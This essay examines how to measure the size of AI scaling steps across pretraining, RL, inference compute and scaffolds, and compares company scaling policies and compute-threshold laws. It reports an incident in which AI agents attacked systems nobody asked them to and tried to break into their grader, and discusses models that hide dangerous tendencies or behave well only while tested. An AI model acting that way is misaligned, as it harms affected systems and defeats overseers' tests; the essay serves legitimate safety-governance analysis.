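# Measuring the size of a scaling step when AI capability grows along many axes

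## What a scaling step is and why its size matters

A scaling step is the change from one AI system to the next more capable one, whatever caused the gain. The cause may be a larger training run, a better training method, more computing power at the time of use, or new software around an old model. Some plans for developing AI safely depend on keeping these steps small and testing each system before taking the next step, so they need a way to measure a step's size. The usual measure has been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute is easy to define, but it covers only one of several ways AI systems improve.

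### The case for small steps

Suppose a developer has tested a system and found it safe enough to use, and the next system is only slightly more capable. If the new system fails, it can do little more damage than the old one could have, so people should survive the failure and be able to study it. The tests on the old system should also still be informative, because the old system could already do most of what the new one can. A developer who jumps from a weak system to a very strong one loses both advantages.

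*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the premise behind this, which it calls "approximate continuity". The premise is that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps. If this holds, a developer can discover mistaken assumptions by testing as capabilities grow, and can prepare for what the next few rounds of scaling may plausibly bring instead of for an arbitrarily powerful machine. For instance, it can improve its detection of misuse as models get better at hacking, and strengthen the sealed environments models run in before the models can copy themselves out.

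The recent OpenAI-Hugging Face incident is an example of a survivable failure. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the grader that was scoring their work, but the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned that a more capable swarm, equally at odds with its developers' intentions, could have done catastrophic damage.

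Whether a failure is survivable depends on how dangerous the starting system is as well as on the size of the step. A small step up from a harmless system produces a nearly harmless one. Small steps don't give this protection once a system can already do grave damage, because the next system can do slightly more. They help most if they begin early and if someone stops scaling when they see trouble.

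Size is also different from speed. A developer could release a system every three years, each a large jump from the last, or release one every month with only small changes. Shah and colleagues' premise concerns only jumps relative to the inputs. It assumes nothing about progress per year, which they think automated research could make very fast. Speed still matters, because testing takes time.

All of this assumes that someone can measure "slightly", either before the step or soon after it. A forecast from the inputs would let a developer decline a step that looks too large. A measurement made just after training is still in time if it comes before the developer releases the new model or sets it to work on its successor. A measurement made months into deployment is too late, because the step has already been taken. Shah and colleagues point out that less predictable gains require a wider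 safety margin, and in the extreme case adequate protection becomes impractical.

### The axes

An axis is one source of capability gain. Five of them matter most here.

Pretraining is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. More pretraining compute generally means a larger model, more text, or both. For example, outside estimates suggest that training compute rose about tenfold from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to its GPT-4, though OpenAI did not disclose the totals.

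In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, and training adjusts the weights to make success more likely. The standard example of a gain from RL compute is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement included a chart showing that o1's score in a mathematics competition rose with RL compute.

RL also requires environments, which are task settings with graders. One example is a faulty program with a set of checks that pass once the model has repaired it. The supply and quality of environments form a separate axis, since the tasks and graders affect how much a model learns from the same compute and whether it learns the wrong thing. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed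 to some recent incidents.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, including any "thinking" it does before it answers. Pretraining improves a model for every task at once, whereas a user can choose how much inference compute to use on each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on a question that needs only intuition.

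A scaffold is software that calls a model repeatedly, keeps a record of the work so far, and gives the model tools such as a web browser or a way to run programs. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the people responsible for the software.

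| Axis | Who controls it | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | The developer | Yes |
| RL compute | The developer, or anyone who trains a freely downloadable model further | Yes |
| RL environments | Whoever runs the RL stage | Yes, through training |
| Inference compute | The developer sets the range on offer; the user chooses within it and pays | No |
| Tools and scaffolds | The developer, other companies, or any user with access to the model | No |

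Pretraining and RL usually happen inside a company, which knows when it has done them and can test the result before release. Inference compute and scaffolds can add capability afterwards, without changing the weights and without the developer knowing. A good scaffold costs little compared with a pretraining run, and once somebody publishes the recipe, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues note that a government might combine a model with classified data or specialised hardware that the developer has never had, so the developer could hardly test for the result. Shah and colleagues rely on continuity, but they concede that outsiders may find a technique that substantially improves models already in wide use. Users would then suddenly have capabilities that no safety test had covered, without anyone having decided to take a scaling step.

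The axes also interact. RL made models better at using long thinking time, and elaborate scaffolds tend to help more when the model is stronger. A developer can also build a gain from inference compute into the next model's weights by letting the current model think for a long time and training the next one on the results.

Some people conclude from this that the underlying model still matters most. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he writes that most other methods are "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Goemans and colleagues grant that the best-known demonstrations of scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, but they answer that cheap additions still let more people reach a dangerous capability, even if the best model determines how far anyone can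 get. That seems right, so a measure of the underlying model alone would catch many large steps but miss some that matter.

### Gates, input measures and output measures

A gate is a rule that requires testing, reporting or waiting once a step exceeds a stated size. Early company policies defined that size in terms of compute. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling and Anthropic's at every fourfold increase. How well a gate works is limited by the measure that triggers it, and the available measures fall into two broad types.

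An input measure counts what went into a system. FLOP is the obvious one, and effective compute also credits improvements in algorithms. A developer knows its planned compute before training begins, so a limit based on an input measure can stop a step in advance. However, an input measure misses progress that comes from anything it doesn't count. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. A gate at 10²⁶ FLOP would not have applied to those models.

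Inference compute widens the gap. Forethought's essay gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute, that is four tenfold increases. The exponent rises by 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, so the model should perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, although its training compute has not changed. The rule is rough, and many methods of using inference compute eventually stop improving performance as more is added.

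An output measure scores what a system can do, usually by giving it tasks. It can detect a gain from any axis if the tasks require the ability that improved and the testers use the system as skillfully as its eventual users will. But no one can score a system until it exists.

Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, falls between the two families. It is a score, but for an unfinished model, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on RL. Pachocki nevertheless proposes gates based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. This is almost exactly the small-step idea, with the size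 of the step set partly by loss.

### Three meanings of "how big was the step?"

The size of a scaling step can mean how much the developer spent, how much better the system scores, or how much more it can do in the world. A step can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

Suppose a developer adds 5 percent to a model's training compute, all of it in RL, and the model's score on a programming test rises from 80 to 88 percent. The step is tiny when measured by spending. Its size on the test is ambiguous, because the score rose by eight points but the failure rate fell by two fifths, from 20 to 12 percent. The effect in the world might be large if 88 percent is the level at which companies stop checking the model's work and leave it running overnight. It might also be close to nothing if the jobs that companies care about depend on some other skill that has not improved. Shah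 and colleagues rely on this last possibility when they treat a sudden gain in one narrow ability as tolerable, since other abilities will probably limit the system on real tasks.

Forethought observes that if a system reaches a new level only by using 100 times the inference compute, its developer can at first run only a hundredth as many copies. Two systems with the same score may therefore have very different initial effects on the world.

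Whether people survive a failure depends on what the system can do in the world, which is the hardest of the three to measure and the last to become known. Spending and scores are used as proxies for it, but neither is a good guide to how well old test results apply to a new model. A developer might reach the same score through more pretraining or through RL on a new set of tasks, and the RL might give the model habits that nobody thought to test for in its predecessor.

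### Thresholds

The main objection to this approach is that a step can be small by every available measure and still take a system past a point where its behaviour changes qualitatively. Such points exist, since asking a model to reason in writing before it answers helps only above a certain scale. Shah and colleagues also accept that some future level of coherent reasoning might produce several abilities at once.

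A more troubling threshold is the point at which a system gains the opportunity to misbehave. A system that would seize power if it could may show no sign of this while it is too weak to succeed, and a system that can recognise a test may behave well until the test ends. Evidence from below the threshold would then be a poor guide to behaviour above it, however short the distance between them. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being evaluated as pretraining improves. He also says of future capabilities that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

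In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who has to stop rather than just slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. His comparison is about speed, but it also applies to step size. Short steps towards an edge are safer than long ones only if developers learn something from each step about where the edge is.

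Defenders of small steps reply that such steps usually do reveal something. Shah and colleagues judge that very large jumps in performance are rare, particularly when developers measure at close intervals, and that a system seldom goes from hopeless to reliable at a task in a single round of scaling. They can accept surprises that are moderate in size, infrequent and confined to one ability. Small steps also change fewer things at once, which makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause. A small step can still hide a threshold, but the developer is less likely to cross several together or to cross one without any warning.

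The reply is reassuring only to the extent that dangerous tendencies first appear in a clumsy, detectable form, in systems too weak to do much harm. The Hugging Face incident suggests that they sometimes do. A system that can tell a test from real use might give no such warning, so a smaller step protects only partially against it.

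## What company policies and laws count as a step

A gate needs a written definition of the step that triggers it. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each based that definition on a multiple of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. All three have since replaced the multiple with a judgement about capability. Anthropic dropped it between its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI between its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had a multiple, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not. Laws in Europe and the United States still start from compute, usually as a fixed total.

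| Document | What counts as a step | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning and tool improvements | Test for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic, 2025 (same triggers since October 2024) | 4× effective compute, or six months of such improvements | Carry out a full assessment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A public model judged "significantly more capable", or an internal one judged significantly riskier | Publish a risk analysis, in addition to a report every 3–6 months |
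| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2× effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Test for dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold | Run automated tests and report the results internally |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Test for dangerous capabilities |
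| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain in capability | Carry out a full assessment |
| EU AI Act | Total training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Meet the duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | A modification by another company that uses more than a third of the original training compute | The modifying company takes on a provider's duties |
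| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | A change that undermines the earlier case for accepting the model's risks | Update the report on the model |
| California's SB 53 | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP, then each new or "substantially modified" model | Publish a transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents |

### Multiples of effective compute

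Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. The company also wanted a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous level of capability. The effective compute of a model that only just passed its tests could therefore grow fourfold before the next round and still be short of the dangerous level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. This holds only if every gain is counted in effective compute. If uncounted gains from better fine-tuning or tools were worth more than a 1.5-fold increase, they could use up the remaining margin between two tests.

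The policy's second trigger for such gains was the passage of three months. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened this to six months because the shorter cycle had led its teams to test often rather than well. At the same time it dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining in its changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold trigger, although the safety of waiting between tests depends on the buffer.

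By 2025, Anthropic required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met that description if it showed a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to risk. It also met it after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities, including better prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic measured these methods in calendar time because, it explained, it did not yet have a metric for their effect. The axes other than pretraining therefore shared one time threshold, which was the same whether the six months brought a minor prompting trick or a new way to train models to reason.

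Anthropic sensibly compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, not the last one it had released, so it could not avoid an assessment by splitting a large step into smaller ones. Three successive 1.7-fold increases, for example, multiply to 4.9-fold, and the third triggers an assessment. If a model came out just below a dangerous threshold, the employee in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold until stronger safeguards were in place. This is the clearest example of the small-step idea, because the permitted step shrinks as the danger gets closer.

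OpenAI chose a smaller multiple, promising to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred, and more often if necessary to catch any non-trivial change. One of its illustrative scenarios involves no extra compute. Staff discover a much more effective prompting technique, and their forecast for a model still in training rises to the highest level of cybersecurity risk, which triggers an urgent review. OpenAI had evidently considered such steps, but it gave no way to measure them.

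Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had the widest spacing between tests, which were planned for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, testing at every twofold increase results in six rounds of tests, compared with three rounds at every fourfold increase and two at every sixfold increase.

### A twentyfold increase that counts as less than two

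All three multiples can miss a large increase in RL compute. Suppose a developer spends 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining for each of two successive models, but raises RL from 0.05 × 10²⁶ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. RL compute grows 20-fold, but total training compute grows only 1.9-fold, from 1.05 × 10²⁶ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the algorithms are equally efficient, this step falls below both a fourfold threshold and OpenAI's twofold one.

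The cause is RL's small share of the starting total. If that share is *s* and RL grows by a factor of *k* while pretraining stays the same, the total grows by a factor of

1 + *s*(*k* − 1).

Here *s* is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. RL would have to grow 22-fold to double the total, 64-fold to quadruple it and 106-fold to trigger a sixfold gate. After that doubling, RL would make up about half of the total, so a further sevenfold increase in RL would be enough to quadruple the new total. Such a gate is least sensitive to RL when RL is a small part of the budget, which is also when a developer can multiply it most cheaply.

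The example overstates how well the gate detects added RL, because it counts an operation spent on RL the same as one spent on pretraining. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mixture of data such as code and science. By that measure, the two models in the example would be the same size, and only the six-month clock would register the difference. It would take experiments to determine whether twenty times as much RL makes a model much more capable.

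Thinking time and tools don't count toward the size of the step. If the developer also lets the second model think for a hundred times as long and gives it a web browser and a computer to run programs on, the step is still 1.9-fold, because none of this uses training compute. By Forethought's rough rule, the extra thinking alone would be equivalent to a 25-fold increase in pretraining compute, which is several times the largest increase that any of the three companies allowed without a test.

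In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about three months after Claude 3 Opus, previously its most capable model. In one of the company's internal tests, a model had to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source project, given the code and a plain-language description of the change. Claude 3 Opus solved 38 percent of these problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent. Anthropic acknowledged the improvement but reported that the new model had not reached the fourfold increase in effective compute at which its policy required the full set of evaluations.

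Anthropic did give the model to the UK's AI Safety Institute for testing before release. The 26-point gain was also on a single test that Anthropic made itself, and fixing bugs is not dangerous in itself. But the skill was relevant to the policy, because Anthropic later chose the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks without help as the checkpoint on the way to its thresholds for automated AI research. If a gate stays closed while the score on such a skill rises by 26 points, it isn't measuring the step that matters. One remedy would be to predict test scores in advance from effective compute, and to revise the gate whenever a model beat the prediction by more than a set margin.

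### Judgement in place of a number

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Two events require an additional analysis between reports. The first is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The second occurs when Anthropic determines that a model used only inside the company could pose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly greater than those it has already publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish an analysis.

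The policy does not define "significantly" with a number, so Anthropic can respond to a gain on any axis, including those that its old policy could cover only with a time-based trigger. The rule for internal models is also an improvement, since a company can use a model to develop its successor long before outsiders have access to it. However, the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be some time after its staff began using the model. Outsiders also have no number against which to check a decision that a new model was not significantly better.

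Anthropic's policy now mentions effective compute only in a footnote about the speed of AI progress. One of the company's thresholds for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI itself. The footnote gives the example of a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years of such growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic has revised this threshold more than once and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

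OpenAI explained its own change by pointing to reasoning models. Advances in reasoning, OpenAI wrote, could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which let it release better models more often. Its 2025 framework therefore covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risk. The examples reach well beyond training runs:

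- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- any agent, even one used only internally, that substantially extends what AI can do;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it;
- an incremental update, or a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

As written, this is the broadest of the company definitions. A new scaffold could qualify, and so could an update that leaves the model's name unchanged. The last example, an unexpected increase, is hard to apply because somebody has to discover the increase first. OpenAI has automated tests that it can run often, with threshold scores set in advance, but it requires them only for deployments that the framework already covers. An internal committee decides unclear cases. When OpenAI fine-tunes or shrinks a model that was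 below its "High" threshold, the resulting model needs no extra safety measures by default. The framework's change log lists twelve key changes but omits the removal of the twofold trigger.

This framework may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising it in August 2026, after a model called Astra had come close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the thresholds two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

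Google DeepMind treats a new model differently from a new version of an existing one. Under version 3.1 of its policy, a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company. Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, are exempt. A later version of the model gets a lighter check, typically after each round of post-training (the stages that follow pretraining, including RL). Staff look at its size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. They repeat the full assessment only if the version is materially more capable and they believe the gain could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks.

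Two versions belong to the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The twentyfold increase in RL could therefore produce only a new version, if the developer applied it to the same pretrained model. The RL would still trigger a check, which a rule based on a compute multiple would not have done, but the outcome would depend on whether general benchmarks reflected what the model had learned from RL. Google DeepMind also tries to run its danger tests with realistic scaffolds and inference compute. It sets alarms somewhat below each critical level to allow for growth before the next assessment. These alarms serve the same purpose as Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, but Google DeepMind again gives no number.

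All three companies now consider mainly how close a system is to a dangerous level, and only secondarily how far it has moved. This is reasonable, and Astra shows that it can have consequences, but the case for small steps depends on how far a system moves. A system could make an enormous jump and finish just below every threshold. The developer's earlier tests would then be a poor guide to the model, but no threshold would require the developer to slow down. The only triggers still based on the size of a step are the vaguer ones, "significantly more capable" and "material", and each company decides for itself when they apply.

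### Fixed totals and modified models in law

The main legal thresholds depend on a model's total training compute, not on the size of the step from an earlier model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk once its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure. Both models in the RL example exceed all of these thresholds, so the step between them doesn't change which of these laws apply. By contrast, a 2 percent increase from 0.99 × 10²⁶ to 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP would bring a model under the California law.

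SB 53's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. A model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL is therefore a frontier model in California, although its pretraining alone would fall below the threshold.

Once a model passes the law's threshold, SB 53 requires something like a measurement of steps. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't quantify "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This leaves the definition to the companies, most of whose policies rely on similar adjectives. OpenAI, for example, has a separate document on how its practices meet the California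 law and the European code, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both its legal and voluntary measures against the most serious risks.

The European Commission has a numerical rule for modified models, but it applies only when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modifying company counts as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is equivalent to a 1.33-fold increase in total compute, far lower than any of the companies' multiples. In the RL example, the extra RL adds 0.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the original 1.05 × 10²⁶, or about 90 percent, so another company that did it would clearly exceed the threshold. If the original developer did the same work on the same pretrained model, it would count under the guidelines as a further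 stage in the life of one model, even though the gain in capability would be identical.

Of these instruments, the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering every axis. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to think that the case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include further post-training, access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before it offers the changed model in the EU. It must also send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Google DeepMind's rule for new versions has almost the same wording as the code, and both rely on the developer's opinion of whether a change is material.

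In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed how the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and the UK's emerging code for frontier AI treat inference. All three base their thresholds on training compute or comparable benchmarks, and he found that none attaches an obligation to inference. The compute totals in the California and New York laws, which he did not compare, don't either. The EU's Code of Practice is a partial exception, because using more inference compute can oblige a signatory to update a report. But the code doesn't specify how much inference triggers this duty, and the duty falls on the developer who signed the code, not on a customer who builds a powerful scaffold around the model.

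The gap has practical causes. A training run is long and expensive, and regulators can identify the developer behind it. Inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by other programs, and the company that serves the model may be neither its developer nor its user. Monitoring these requests, unlike monitoring a training run, also intrudes on users' privacy. Still, Ansari judged that fifteen of the twenty inference controls he examined already have a technical basis in commercial products. The controls work best when the company running the model cooperates. He considered none adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model. A law could probably require a large cloud provider to report unusually heavy inference by one customer, but it would do little about a person who downloads a model and runs it for a month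 on their own machines.

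## Effective compute: how it is calculated and what it assumes

Effective compute, the unit behind the early company gates, comes from a regularity in pretraining. When developers use one method to train language models of several sizes, pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. The curve is close to a power law:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*p*)

Here *C* is training compute and *E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The constants *a* and *p* come from fitting the curve to real models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured *p* at 0.093 for small modern models. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of the avoidable loss, *L* − *E*.

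A better method reaches the same loss with less compute. If it needs only *C*/*g* where the old method needed *C*, then *g* is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It follows that a run of *C* FLOP with the new method matches a run of *g* × *C* FLOP with the old one:

effective compute = *g* × *C*

If the old method needs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, *g* is 4. A developer who spends the full 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method has an effective compute of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in operations of the old method. Despite the word "algorithmic", *g* usually includes gains from better training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" in an unrelated sense, for the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do when it runs AI researchers.

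In the example from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year of doubled progress. With *p* at 0.093, the avoidable loss falls by about 18 percent in the normal year and about 34 percent in the fast one. If compute triples in the fast year, as it does in the normal one, efficiency has to grow 27-fold. Requiring tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute would mean one round in the normal year and three in the fast one.

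Forecasters still use the formula. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines growth in hardware, investment and algorithmic efficiency to estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly growth of about fivefold for the training compute of the largest models and two- to sixfold for efficiency. Multiplied together, these give 10- to 30-fold yearly growth in effective compute. At those rates, effective compute would quadruple every five to seven months.

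### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

A developer can count *C* but has to infer *g* by comparing methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this using published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on predicting text from standard collections. It used a scaling law with separate terms for the number of weights and the amount of training text, let both count for more the later a model appeared, and estimated how quickly their effect grew. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The conference version of the paper gives a wider interval for the halving time, about 2 to 22 months.

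Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Their method also treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers may choose how much compute to spend partly because of how good their methods are, which outsiders can't observe. The fit may then credit compute with gains that came from the method, or the reverse. Anson Ho has since conceded, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

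Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score *S*, which they fitted to results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

*S* = *k* × ln(*C*) + *b*,

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the method. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. But the estimates ran from 1- to 50-fold, largely because *k* differed between the three families.

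Two other analyses compared released models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fitted a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separated the effects of compute, release date and developer across 809 models, and found a shared efficiency gain of 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024.

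Controlled experiments give lower figures. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with particular improvements removed, then extrapolated to larger ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025.

| Source | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year |
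|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction by 231 models | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | Combined benchmark score | 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Mertens and colleagues | One broad knowledge test, 809 models | About 3.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, ten easy benchmarks | 1.57× |

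Ho's own best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. That range is too wide for a gate to work. Suppose a developer repeats last year's training run with this year's methods and the same compute. The model stays below a fourfold gate if efficiency has doubled, but if efficiency has risen 50-fold, effective compute has quadrupled almost three times.

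A developer can narrow the range by running experiments on its own methods, which outsiders can't do. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, therefore judged effective compute suitable for companies' internal policies but not yet for regulation. He also noted that effective compute is hard to establish before training because it depends on measured performance. This removes part of the advantage of an input measure.

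Errors in *g* mattered less while training compute was growing fast. In Mertens and colleagues' data, frontier training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, and they attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. Their data end in March 2025, so the results give less reason to discount errors in *g* in 2026, when Anthropic advanced the frontier with models that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

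### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

The formula treats *g* as a constant, which is correct only if the old and new methods have the same exponent. Let the old method's avoidable loss fall as *C*^(−*p*) and the new one's as *C*^(−*q*). Setting the two losses equal gives

*g*(*C*) = constant × *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1).

If *q* equals *p*, the gain is the same at every scale. If *q* is a quarter larger than *p*, the gain grows 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, even if nobody improves the method further.

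Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing Transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. But the assumption held for a group of smaller refinements introduced after 2017, since removing them all from a modern Transformer hardly changed the exponent.

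The changes that depend on scale appear to account for most of the historical progress. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the Transformer and from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from algorithmic progress may have been only 20-fold. These totals depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. I trust the finding that *g* varies with scale more than the figure of 3,360.

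The choice of baseline determines the apparent rate of progress. In one illustration, Gundlach and colleagues take a series of ever larger Transformers that all include mixture-of-experts, a twofold improvement in efficiency. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but remains a constant twofold when measured against plain Transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, also argues that a single change of design can look like years of continuing invention. A gate should therefore compare each model with a recent predecessor rather than a fixed baseline from years ago.

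Scale also limits what a new algorithm can do on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual multiplication, *g* × *C*, misspecified. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms add capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that model, a sudden, large improvement in algorithms at constant compute would produce a smaller step than *g* × *C* implies.

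Underestimating a scaling step is more dangerous for a gate than overestimating it. If a new method's advantage grows with scale, a developer that measures it in small experiments and applies the result to a full training run will underestimate the step.

### Gains that overlap

Developers adopt many improvements at once, and multiplying the separate gains can overstate the combined gain. For the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the change from LSTMs to Transformers, the product of the separate gains was 21.7-fold, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient.

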